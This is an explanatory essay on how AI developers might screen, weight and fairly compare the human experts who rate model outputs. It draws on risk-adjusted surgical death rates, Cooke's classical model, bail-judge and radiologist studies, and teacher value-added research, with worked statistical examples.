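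An interview like this can check whether an applicant's account of their career is consistent, and it costs little to repeat for thousands of people. It doesn't show whether they will judge answers well. The work may also have little to do with their career. Katya's first project was to write prompts, ideal answers and rubrics, and it ended within days. In her second, she assessed chatbot conversations, many of which seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. She got 45 minutes' notice of the training session, which was on a Sunday evening.

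She may not be unusual. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Unhappy workers may have been more likely to answer a union's survey, and the figure may not hold for highly paid specialists, since the median respondent earned $15 an hour. But screening a lawyer thoroughly achieves little if the vendor then assigns that lawyer work outside their expertise.

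### What laboratories keep to themselves

Chalkidis read the public documents for six families of models from five companies, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4 in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each described their raters in some detail once, in 2022 or 2023, and then largely stopped. OpenAI gave no information on selection for GPT-4 or its successors. For Claude 3 and 4, Anthropic said it used several companies that recruit and manage data workers. Google said it considered gender, age and ethnicity for certain projects, but did not say whether those projects included preference ratings. For Google's open model Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, Chalkidis found nothing on how the companies hired, chose or prepared raters.

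An outsider can't tell how many people rate a leading model's replies, what test they took, how many failed it or how often they agree with each other. Some recent documents don't make clear whether the company used human ratings at all. Coyne's 2026 analysis of selection rules at OpenAI and Anthropic still used the rules from the 2022 papers.

Chalkidis suggests several reasons besides secrecy why companies leave out details about how they collect ratings. They now write more about new capabilities, may have changed little in how they collect ratings, and rely more on model-generated data. But these reasons would not explain leaving out a pass mark or an agreement rate, either of which takes one sentence to report.

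### Do credentials and entry tests predict good work?

There is little evidence about which screening criteria select good raters. In the wound study described earlier, qualifications predicted accuracy but years of work did not. This is a reason to doubt minimum-experience rules like GDPval's, though a weak one for law or software. Anthropic chose raters who wrote well, and their agreement with its researchers was low, but it never collected ratings from bad writers for comparison.

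To find out whether a screening test works, a developer would have to hire some people who fail it and compare their later work with that of people who pass. OpenAI came close to this with its unscreened group, but Ouyang and colleagues reported how often the group's members agreed with each other rather than how often they were right.

A company that hires only raters who pass its screening test can easily underestimate how useful the test is. Everyone it hired scored well, so their scores differ little, and those differences may barely predict who does good work. The test could still have kept out hundreds of people who would have done badly. Similarly, height doesn't predict much about success among professional basketball players, because few short people are selected in the first place.

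### How long a test has to be

Suppose a developer wants to hire raters who judge 85% of items correctly and turn away those who manage only 75%. It is willing to let in a 75% rater one time in twenty, and wants to accept an 85% rater at least four times in five. The number of test questions it needs is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.85 − 0.75)]² ≈ 103

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and 80% in the developer's requirements. The square roots measure how much luck affects a single question for each kind of rater. The formula divides by the gap between the two raters and squares the result, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the length of the test. The pass mark would be about 82%.

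Comparing two candidates takes more questions, because luck affects both scores. With the same error rates, each candidate would have to answer about 197 questions.

Real tests are often much shorter. On a test with 20 questions, the standard error of a score is about 9 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference the developer is trying to detect. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, a rater whose true accuracy is 75% passes 41% of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 85% fails 17% of the time.

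Meta's third test had 31 questions, and candidates had to agree with the team on at least 27. Someone who agrees with the team 75% of the time in the long run would pass only about 8% of the time, so the test screens out most weak candidates. But someone who agrees 85% of the time would fail about half the time, and someone who agrees 90% of the time would fail about one time in five. Meta could reject this many good candidates if it had plenty of applicants, but a company looking for liver specialists probably couldn't.

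A developer also can't simply write a longer test. If each question took an hour, as GDPval's comparisons did, 103 questions would take a specialist more than two and a half working weeks. A short entry test can reject clearly unsuitable people, but to tell good raters from very good ones, the developer has to measure them as they work, for instance with gold questions.

### Weighting experts instead of rejecting them

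A developer can also keep all its experts and give the better ones more influence. Risk analysts have done this for decades with a method called the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). They use it for questions with no direct data, such as when a restless volcano will erupt.

The analyst mixes in seed questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each one, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

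The calibration score *C* measures how well an expert's results fit those percentages:

*C* = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*))

*N* is the number of seed questions, *sᵢ* is the share of true answers that fell in range *i*, *pᵢ* is the share that should have fallen there, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

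An expert could be well calibrated just by giving very wide ranges, so the method also scores informativeness, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow compared with the span of plausible answers. Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their informativeness score, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions.

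Suppose two experts each answer 20 seed questions. The cautious expert's four ranges contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers, exactly as they should, so *C* is 1. The bold expert's ranges were too narrow and contain 3, 7, 7 and 3, so *C* is about 0.10. Even if the bold expert's informativeness is twice as high, the cautious one gets about 83% of the total weight, regardless of either expert's seniority or reputation.

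Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, tested whether these weights beat a simple average on questions that the analyst had not used to set them. In each of 33 studies, they set the weights on some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted panel beat the equally weighted one in 26 studies, which would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good. On the questions used to set the weights, it won in even more studies, all but one, so some of its apparent advantage there came from fitting the weights to chance patterns in the experts' answers.

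Robert Clemen had raised this problem in 2008, in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*. He left out one seed question at a time, predicted it from the others, and found that weighting did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Defenders of the method reply that this check is biased against it, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the prediction for that same question.

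Other objections remain. Panels often answer only about ten seed questions, so luck has a large effect on the weights, and one or two experts can get nearly all the influence. The comparisons also measure panels by the same mixture of calibration and informativeness that is used to set the weights. And the seed questions have to resemble the real ones, which nobody can fully check until the real answers are known.

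Applying this to raters would require some changes, because someone who picks the better of two replies gives no ranges. A developer could instead ask raters how likely a stated dose is to be safe, then check whether about 80% of the doses they call 80% likely to be safe are in fact safe. This only works where someone can eventually establish the answer.

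## Adjusting outcome records for case mix

Entry tests and seed questions measure how experts do on tasks that somebody set for them. To judge experts by their results at work instead, a developer needs risk adjustment, which estimates how many bad outcomes an average expert would have had with the same cases. It takes four steps:

1. Pool the cases of many experts and fit a model that predicts the outcome from features of the case. Use only features that existed before the expert started work.
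2. Use the model to predict the risk in each case, then add up the risks across each expert's cases. The sum is the expert's expected number of bad outcomes.
3. Divide the number of bad outcomes the expert actually had by the expected number. An observed-to-expected ratio below 1 means better results than average.
4. Move each ratio towards 1, and move it further when the expert has had few cases. This is shrinkage.

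### How New York rates heart surgery

New York State set up a system for the first three steps in 1989, according to the University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative*. The state publishes results for hospitals and individual surgeons. The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State* (2018) covers operations from 2013 to 2015, and a 2023 edition covers 2017 to 2019.

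Hospitals send the department about 40 facts about each patient. Its statisticians keep the ones that help predict death in hospital or within 30 days of surgery, and fit a logistic regression:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the patient's probability of dying, each *x* is a risk factor and each β is its weight. With the weights for bypass operations in 2013–2015, a 60-year-old man with a body mass index of 28 and none of the listed conditions has a risk of about 0.3%. An 80-year-old man with the same body mass index who is on dialysis and recently had heart failure has a risk of about 4.3%. If we pick one patient who died and one who survived, there is an 81% chance that this model gives the higher risk to the one who died.

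The adjustment can make a large difference. The table compares two hospitals' results for heart valve surgery, with or without a bypass.

| Hospital | Operations | Deaths | Death rate | Expected rate | Observed / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU Hospitals Center | 1,330 | 25 | 1.88% | 1.86% | 1.01 |
| Maimonides Medical Center | 461 | 11 | 2.39% | 4.41% | 0.54 |

NYU had the lower death rate, but its patients were at much lower risk, and its results were about average for such patients. Maimonides had about half the expected deaths and was one of four hospitals in the state whose results were better than average by more than chance would easily explain. New York multiplies each hospital's ratio of actual to expected deaths by the statewide death rate, 3.03% for these operations, to get a "risk-adjusted" rate that is easier for patients to read.

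### Two surgeons

A smaller example shows how much such a comparison can settle. Suppose the model predicts that 2% of low-risk patients and 12% of high-risk patients will die.

| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 50 | 180 |
| High-risk patients | 150 | 20 |
| Deaths | 15 | 8 |
| Crude death rate | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| Expected deaths | 1 + 18 = 19 | 3.6 + 2.4 = 6 |
| Observed / expected | 0.79 | 1.33 |
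| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.44 to 1.30 | 0.57 to 2.63 |

By crude death rate, A looks almost twice as dangerous as B. After adjustment, A looks better than average and B worse.

The intervals come from a formula in the New Jersey Department of Health's *Cardiac Surgery in New Jersey*, which applies much the same method as New York to operations from 2022 and 2023. With *D* deaths and *E* expected deaths, the limits are

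lower = (*D* / *E*) × (1 − 1/(9*D*) − 1.96/(3√*D*))³

upper = ((*D* + 1) / *E*) × (1 − 1/(9(*D* + 1)) + 1.96/(3√(*D* + 1)))³

The adjustment reversed the surgeons' ranking, but the evidence for the new ranking is weak. Both surgeons' intervals include 1, so either could be average. If they were equally good, there would still be about a one in six chance of B having eight or more of their 23 combined deaths.

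### Shrinking the ratios

Shrinkage combines a surgeon's record with what we would have guessed about any surgeon before seeing it. A convenient way to write down that guess is a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve that covers only positive numbers. Suppose surgeons' true ratios have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation σ of 0.2, which puts about 95% of surgeons between 0.65 and 1.43. The best estimate of a surgeon's true ratio is then

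(*k* + *D*) / (*k* + *E*), where *k* = 1/σ² = 25

This has the same effect as adding 25 observed deaths and 25 expected deaths to every surgeon's record. For A, the estimate is (25 + 15) / (25 + 19) = 0.91. For B, it is (25 + 8) / (25 + 6) = 1.06. On these assumptions, the probability that A is the better surgeon is about 75%. A developer who can record only one of them should pick A, but would be wrong about one time in four even if the risk model were perfect.

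The choice of σ can greatly change the adjusted ratio. University Hospital in Brooklyn did only 36 bypass operations in 2015, and six of the patients died, while New York's model expected fewer than one death. The ratio of actual to expected deaths was about 8. It shrinks to an unalarming 1.20 with σ at 0.2, but only to 2.1 with σ at 0.5. The larger figure seems more believable, because the hospital's valve patients also died at 3.4 times the expected rate in 2013–2015. A developer can estimate σ by measuring how widely the ratios vary across experts and subtracting the variation that chance would produce. For an average expert, the variance due to chance is about 1/*E*.

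New York and New Jersey publish their rates unshrunk, with intervals, and leave readers to take account of the uncertainty. In New Jersey's figures, for example, St. Joseph's University Medical Center has a risk-adjusted bypass death rate of 3.98%, more than twice the state's 1.70%, but its interval of 1.45% to 8.66% includes the state rate.

### Picking the top of a noisy ranking

Chance distorts the results more when a developer picks the best of many experts than when they compare two. If 20 surgeons are all exactly average and each has six expected deaths, the one with the best record will typically have about two deaths through luck alone, a ratio of observed to expected deaths of 0.33. A developer who recruits this surgeon as a star should expect six deaths in the next set of similar patients. Statisticians call this return to the average regression to the mean. With 100 such surgeons,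 the best record would typically show about one death, even though that surgeon is also only average.

Hospitals with small caseloads are the most likely to top a ranking by death rate. Three of New York's 38 hospitals had no bypass deaths in 2015, which would put them joint first. They had operated on 97, 117 and 176 people, and the model predicted only about one or two deaths at each. None of the three differed from the state average by more than chance could explain, and only the hospital in Brooklyn did. In New Jersey's latest figures, only one of the 16 hospitals with enough operations to rate differed by that much, and it had fewer deaths than expected.

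Shrinkage helps because it makes a short, lucky record less likely to rank above a long, good one. A surgeon with one death against two expected has a ratio of 0.50, and one with 30 deaths against 40 expected has a ratio of 0.75. With σ at 0.2, shrinkage changes these to 0.96 and 0.85, so the surgeon with the longer record moves ahead. If everyone has the same number of expected deaths, shrinkage leaves the order unchanged and only makes the developer's expectations more realistic.

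Rare outcomes make this worse. With σ at 0.2, a surgeon's own record counts for less than the starting guess until there are 25 expected deaths. At New York's bypass death rate, that takes about 1,600 operations, and the average hospital in the state did about 220 in 2015. Raters are easier to measure. If an average rater gets 20% of items wrong, 125 items produce 25 expected errors, if someone can establish the right answers.

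### When the predicted risks are wrong

This comparison assumes that the model's risks are right for each surgeon's patients. Suppose A's "high-risk" patients really faced a 6% risk of death, not 12%. A's expected deaths would fall to 1 + 9 = 10, and A's ratio would rise from 0.79 to 1.5. B's would still be 1.33, so the order would reverse again, as it does whenever the true risk of A's high-risk patients is below about 6.8%. As with crude death rates, more operations would not reveal the mistake.

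Errors can also go the other way. A may get patients who are frail in ways the records don't show. No formula can adjust for unrecorded severity, so the model predicts too few deaths and A's ratio comes out too high. *Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies* tested four methods of case-mix adjustment in comparisons of treatments and found that none adequately removed the bias.

A recorded risk factor can also mean different things at different hospitals. The health researcher J. Nicholl called ignoring this the "constant risk fallacy". *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) illustrates it with two identical hospitals. Each treats 7,000 patients, 1,000 at each level of a seven-level index of other illnesses, and 1,500 of them die. The first hospital records the index correctly, but the second often misses illnesses,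 so its patients look healthier than they are. The model therefore predicts 1,500 deaths at the first hospital and only 743 at the second, which gives ratios of actual to predicted deaths of 1.00 and 2.02. The adjustment makes the comparison unfair, because the two hospitals have the same raw death rate.

The problem can arise even when everyone records the facts accurately. Emergency patients are usually sicker than others, so a model predicts a higher death rate for them. If one hospital admits many people with minor problems as emergencies, the model will predict too many deaths there, and the hospital will look better than it is.

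Mohammed and colleagues looked for both problems in about 286,000 admissions to four English hospitals between 2005 and 2007. They started with the risk *p̂* that the national model predicted for each patient, and fitted

logit(*p*) = logit(*p̂*) + *aₕ* + *gₕx*

where logit(*p*) is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), *aₕ* is hospital *h*'s overall difference from the national model and *x* is a risk factor. If *gₕ* is close to zero, the risk factor predicts death at that hospital about as well as the national model assumes. If it is far from zero, the factor needs investigating.

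Sex and the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood passed this test, and the effect of age was tiny. Emergency admission failed at every hospital in every period. It raised the odds of death by more than the model allowed for, and the excess ranged from 38% to 355%. Admission policies seem to be part of the reason. In the second year, 20.4% of emergency patients at the hospital with the lowest mortality ratio left or died on the day they arrived, compared with 11.0% at the hospital with the highest. Across the four hospitals, 4.6% of these same-day emergency patients died, compared with 10.7% of those who stayed longer.

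The test can't prove that a risk factor is unfair, because a hospital might treat its emergency patients badly and deserve a high ratio. Mohammed and colleagues say that no statistical method can distinguish an unfair risk factor from bad care, so someone has to find out how each hospital admits patients and records their illnesses.

### What defenders of adjustment say

Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009), in *Monitoring mortality*, replied on behalf of the unit that produced the English ratios. They accepted that poor recording affects the ratios, but argued that the size of the effect is what matters, and that the example of the two identical hospitals was extreme and artificial. This reply is fair for the index of other illnesses, because its effect in the four real hospitals was much smaller than in the example and was no longer significant by the third period, as hospitals recorded more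 diagnoses per patient. The reply is weaker for emergency admission, where the discrepancies were large and persisted.

Defenders also point to Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust whose high mortality ratio helped to expose poor care. But Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* reports that a 2009 guide based on mortality data named the trust among England's five most improved, at about the time the regulator was calling it "appalling".

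*Using hospital standardised mortality ratios to assess quality of care* suggests that the ratios may be better suited to tracking one hospital over time than to comparing hospitals. Tracking one hospital avoids differences between hospitals' recording habits, but a hospital's own habits also change. All four of the English hospitals recorded more diagnoses per patient over the years, which would lower their ratios even if care stayed the same.

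New York's department acknowledges that differences in recording can distort its results. It checks samples of medical records and makes hospitals correct serious errors. It also left out 610 patients in cardiogenic shock, a state of dangerously low blood pressure. It did this partly because its data don't always show how great these patients' risk is, and partly so that surgeons wouldn't turn such patients away to protect their scores.

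Another remedy is to use measurements instead of labels. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* describes two identical unconscious stroke patients, one recorded as having a stroke and the other as having fainted. A model that uses the diagnosis would give them different risks, but their blood test results would be the same at any hospital.

### Fair risks can still give unfair ratios

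Two standardised mortality ratios may not be comparable even if every predicted risk is correct. Manktelow, Evans and Draper show this with data from children's intensive care in *Differences in case-mix can influence the comparison of standardised mortality ratios*.

Suppose two equally skilled surgeons each lose 2% of their low-risk patients, which is average, and 9% of their high-risk patients, when the average is 12%. One treats A's patients and the other treats B's. The surgeon with A's patients has 14.5 deaths on average against 19 expected, a ratio of 0.76. The surgeon with B's patients has 5.4 against 6, a ratio of 0.90. The ratios differ because a larger share of A's patients are high-risk, and those are the patients with whom both surgeons do better than average.

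The remedy is to calculate each surgeon's death rate at each level of risk and apply those rates to the same imaginary set of patients. With 100 low-risk and 100 high-risk patients, each surgeon would have 11 deaths against 14 expected. This method becomes impractical when a model has dozens of risk factors, because there are too many combinations. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) proposes standardising for the predicted risk instead of for every separate factor. That still requires enough patients at each level of risk, and B's 20 high-risk patients would give a very rough estimate.

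### Forecasters who answer different questions

Forecasting has the same problem, because forecasters often choose their questions. The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters can get them by sticking to questions with obvious answers.

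Subtracting a measure of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score corrects for differences in the questions they answer. Suppose one forecaster averages 0.06 on easy questions and another averages 0.19 on hard ones, where lower scores are better. Suppose also that prediction markets, where people bet on events, would have scored 0.05 on the easy questions and 0.22 on the hard ones. The adjusted scores are then +0.01 and −0.03, so the second forecaster did better than the market and the first did slightly worse, even though the first had the better raw score.

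ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of people and AI systems, adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions. Epoch AI explains that some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and others from databases, such as records of armed conflicts or share prices. *The copier line* reports that the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast is due. The benchmark then adds a constant and converts the result to a Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

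Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, had an average adjusted score of −0.0173 on market questions. Adding the constant, 0.0769, gives 0.0596 and an index of 75.6. A forecaster who only copied the market price would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of 72.3. So a forecaster can get a respectable score on these questions without any forecasting skill.

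The measure of difficulty can also mean different things on different questions, as emergency admission does at different hospitals. The price in a market with few traders may be a poor forecast, which makes the question look harder than it is. A forecaster who answers many such questions will get too much credit.

When the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced the index in early 2026, superforecasters led the best AI systems overall by 70.6 to 67.9. That comparison depends heavily on the adjustment. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while the AI systems now answer entirely different ones. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, has an interest in the result, but the point is correct. The superforecasters' market score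 is also based on only 57 questions, yet counts for as much as their score on 521 database questions.

Many questions have no market price. *An IRT forecasting model* instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate forecasters' expertise and events' difficulty together. If good forecasters do badly on an event, the model rates it as difficult, and doing well on it counts for more.

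### Risk factors for demonstrations and prompts

To adjust the records of demonstrators or raters, a developer needs features that predict how hard a task is. Mohammed and colleagues' rule for hospitals, which also works well here, is that a feature is suspect if its value would be recorded differently for the same case at another site. A patient's age meets this standard, but a vendor's "expert-level" tag may not, because another vendor might label the same prompt differently. A vendor that applies the tag to every question containing a medical term will make its raters look better than they are.

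The feature also has to exist before the expert starts work. In New Jersey, 13.4% of bypass patients who developed an infection after surgery died, compared with 1.1% of the others. Infection would predict death very well, but adjusting for it would excuse a surgeon whose carelessness caused it. New Jersey adjusts only for facts from before the operation. One of them, whether the patient was transferred from another hospital, may break Mohammed and colleagues' rule, because the same patient might arrive by transfer at one hospital and directly at another.

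These two tests suggest the following choices.

| Task | Features worth trying | Features to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical demonstrations | Age, blood test values, and anatomy or inflammation that one team scores from scans without knowing the surgeon | Operating time, blood loss, the surgeon's own rating of difficulty |
| Robot demonstrations | The object's starting position, its weight, how tightly the parts fit | Number of failed grasps |
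| Written prompts | Length, language, subject according to one classifier, how often a fixed set of models gets the answer wrong | Difficulty tags from different vendors, time the rater spent |
| Pairs of replies | Difference in length, number of factual claims to check | The rater's stated confidence |

For the pig livers in Oh and colleagues' recordings, one person could score decay and gallbladder colour from the first frames of every video. The developer would still have to check that each feature predicts bad outcomes, and does so equally well for different experts. Different tasks will probably need separate models. Heart surgeons use many models, and *The Society of Thoracic Surgeons Adult Cardiac Surgery Database* lists several recent ones for particular valve operations.

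None of these features helps if only one expert handles the hard cases. Suppose an ordinary rater would get 30% of the hardest medical prompts wrong, and a specialist gets only 15% wrong. If the specialist rates all of them, the model will predict a 15% error rate for such prompts. The specialist's ratio will then be exactly 1, because the model attributes the low error rate to the prompts rather than to the specialist's skill. To separate skill from difficulty, the developer has to give some of those prompts to other raters too.

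## Assigning cases so that experts can be compared

If cases are assigned to experts at random, nobody has to predict how hard the cases are. In the previous section, 150 of surgeon A's 200 patients were high-risk, compared with 20 of B's 200. Suppose the hospital had instead divided the same 400 patients equally between them at random. Each surgeon would get about 85 high-risk patients, and 19 times out of 20 the number would be within ten of that. Even if A got ten more than 85 and B ten fewer, their expected deaths would differ by only two, compared with 13 under the original assignment.

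We can write expert *j*'s average result as

average result = *qⱼ* + *dⱼ*

where *qⱼ* is the expert's own contribution and *dⱼ* is the average difficulty of the expert's cases. Risk adjustment estimates *dⱼ* from recorded features, so it misses anything that nobody wrote down. Random assignment gives every expert the same *dⱼ* apart from luck, whether or not anyone recorded what makes the cases hard. Luck also matters less as cases accumulate.

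Random assignment still leaves some problems. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a surgeon who loses 5% of patients from one who loses 7%, a hospital would have to randomly assign about 2,200 patients to each. If each surgeon always works with the same anaesthetist and nurses, the hospital is comparing teams rather than individual surgeons. Staff may also quietly move a worrying case to the surgeon they trust. The analyst can guard against this by counting each patient under the surgeon they were randomly assigned to, even if another surgeon operated, but this makes real differences between surgeons harder to detect.

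Few hospitals would assign difficult operations at random, since some would go to beginners. Economists therefore look for settings where a rota or a queue already assigns cases almost at random.

### Skill and threshold

Even with identical cases, two experts can make different decisions because one sees more in the evidence or because one needs less evidence before acting.

Suppose each chest X-ray gives a radiologist an impression of how likely pneumonia is. For healthy patients, this impression varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For patients with pneumonia, it varies around a higher number, *d*, with the same standard deviation. The radiologist diagnoses pneumonia whenever the impression exceeds a threshold, *t*. A larger *d* means more skill, and a lower *t* means more willingness to diagnose. The table shows three radiologists who each read 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them from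 patients with pneumonia.

| | Skilled and strict | Skilled and lenient | Less skilled and lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill, *d* | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Threshold, *t* | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| Patients diagnosed | 129 | 227 | 227 |
| Pneumonia found | 69 | 84 | 55 |
| Pneumonia missed | 31 | 16 | 45 |
| False alarms | 60 | 143 | 172 |

A radiologist's diagnosis rate is a poor guide to skill. The two skilled radiologists read images equally well but diagnose very different numbers of people, while the two lenient ones diagnose the same number even though one misses almost three times as many cases as the other.

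*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) studied radiologists at the US Veterans Health Administration. At a given hospital and time, which radiologist reads an X-ray depends largely on who is free. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th raises the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Radiologists also differ in how often they miss pneumonia, from 0.2% of patients at the 10th percentile of miss rates to 1.8% at the 90th. A case counted as missed if the patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one soon afterwards.

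On average, radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also sent more people home with it untreated, like the less skilled radiologist in the table compared with the strict one. If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more patients would have missed fewer cases. Chan and colleagues explain that a radiologist who finds X-rays hard to read has good reason to be lenient, because missing pneumonia is worse than prescribing unnecessary antibiotics.

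False alarms are harder to count than misses, because a healthy patient who gets antibiotics and stays healthy looks like a success. Random assignment helps here too. If *D* is the share of patients a radiologist diagnoses, *M* the share with missed pneumonia and *S* the share who truly have it, then

share of false alarms = *D* − (*S* − *M*)

For the less skilled radiologist, this gives 22.7% − (10% − 4.5%) = 17.2%. Random assignment makes *S* the same for every radiologist, so it cancels out when the analyst compares two of them. The analyst can therefore tell which one raises more false alarms without knowing exactly how common pneumonia is.

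A developer should care more about experts' skill than about their thresholds, because thresholds are easier to change. If a doctor calls too many chatbot replies dangerous, the developer can explain how dangerous a reply must be to count, or ask for a score from 1 to 10 and choose the cut-off itself. Neither helps if the doctor can't tell which replies are dangerous.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

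Bail judges also have thresholds. They decide whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail, and some release more people than others. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where an algorithm scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention, but the judge can overrule it. To separate skill from leniency, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they compared those releases with releasing the 80% whom the algorithm rates as safest.

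We see outcomes only for the defendants whom a judge released, because a defendant in jail can't skip a court date or commit a new offence outside. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

A small example shows how badly it can mislead. Suppose an algorithm gives 50 defendants a low risk score and 50 a high one, and would release the 50 with low scores. The judge also releases 50 people, but a different set:

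- The judge releases 40 of the low-score defendants, and two of them offend.
- The judge releases ten of the high-score defendants, and one of them offends.
- The judge detains the other ten low-score defendants because of something in their files that the algorithm ignores. Five of them would have offended.

The algorithm would have done worse than the judge, but the records make it look slightly better. Of the 50 defendants the judge released, 3 offended, which is 6%. The algorithm would also have released 50, but the records cover only the 40 whom the judge released too, and 2 of those offended, which is 5%. The records don't show that 5 of the other 10, whom the judge detained, would have offended if released. With them included, 7 of the algorithm's 50 would have offended, which is 14%.

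An analyst who didn't know about those five people could say only that the algorithm's true rate is between 4% and 24%, depending on whether none or all of the ten would have offended. This approach is just as uninformative with real data. When Angelova and colleagues assumed the best and worst cases for everyone in detention, they found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

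The researchers narrowed this down using the court's rota, which makes it close to random which judge hears a case in a given shift. Comparing judges who get similar defendants but release different shares of them gives information about the people each judge detained. In the example, the judge released 80% of the low-score group, and 5% of those released offended. Suppose a more lenient judge released 90% of a similar group and 9.5% offended. A straight line through these two points reaches 14%, the algorithm's true rate, at a release rate of 100%. This assumes the line continues in the same direction, but many judges in the city released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers didn't have to extend it far.

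The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overruled the algorithm in 12% of cases when it recommended release and in 54% when it recommended detention. Their decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have at the same release rates, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better choosing their overrides at random.

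A developer would want to copy that 10%, but a CV would be little help in finding them. These judges resembled the others in age, politics and years of experience, and differed mainly in being less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues could estimate from the outcome data how many good judges there were, but their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them.

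Selective labels also affect companies that collect ratings. If a company publishes only the replies its raters approve, users can complain only about approved replies, and a rater who rejects almost everything will seem to make almost no mistakes. The company can fix this cheaply by sending a panel a random sample of rejected replies and counting how many were fine.

### Testing adjusted scores against chance

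Random assignment can also show whether risk adjustment works. If hospitals' adjusted death rates reflect the care they give, patients sent by chance to a badly rated hospital should die more often.

Doyle, Graves and Gruber, in *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality*, used ambulance assignments to compare hospitals. Several ambulance companies often serve the same American neighbourhood, and each tends to favour certain hospitals. The company that responds depends on a rota or on which vehicle is free. For each of 546,700 emergency patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, the researchers calculated the average score of the hospitals to which that patient's ambulance company took its other patients. They then compared patients from the same postcode who had travelled with different companies.

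A company's habits only partly determine where a patient goes. When its usual hospitals had death rates one percentage point higher, the patient's own hospital had a rate about 0.55 points higher. To find the effect of the hospital itself, the analysis divides the difference in deaths between companies' patients by the difference in death rates between the hospitals those patients went to. Going to a hospital whose adjusted death rate was two standard deviations higher, or about 2.6 points, raised a patient's risk of dying within 30 days by 2.1 points (standard error 0.8), from an average of 17.0%.

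So most of the published difference between hospitals seems to be real, though the test is rough. The published rates covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, but most patients in this sample had other conditions. For patients with those three conditions, the estimated effect was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 1.7. Both results are consistent with one extra death per hundred patients for each point of published difference, but also with quite different figures. Patients carried by different ambulance companies had similar ages and illnesses, though their rides varied slightly in length. The method tests hospitals' scores as a group, so an individual hospital's score could still be badly wrong.

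Schools allow a more direct test because head teachers can assign classes to teachers at random. A teacher's "value added" is how much the teacher's pupils improve compared with what their earlier test scores and backgrounds predict. In *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement* (2008), Kane and Staiger calculated it from past records for teachers in Los Angeles. Schools then randomly assigned 156 classrooms within pairs of teachers. If the measure was unbiased, a five-point difference in two teachers' past value added should predict a five-point gap between their new classes. Measures that adjusted for pupils' earlier test scores passed this test. The pupils' gains faded by about half in each of the next two years, so even an unbiased measure of this year's results can overstate a lasting benefit.

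Jesse Rothstein's *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010) gives strong grounds for doubting such measures. Rothstein used the standard methods to estimate the effect of fifth-grade teachers on their pupils' progress in fourth grade. The estimated effects were large, though the true effect must be zero because the pupils hadn't met those teachers yet. Schools in North Carolina were evidently matching pupils to teachers based on how the pupils had been doing, so a teacher could get credit for a class that was going to improve anyway.

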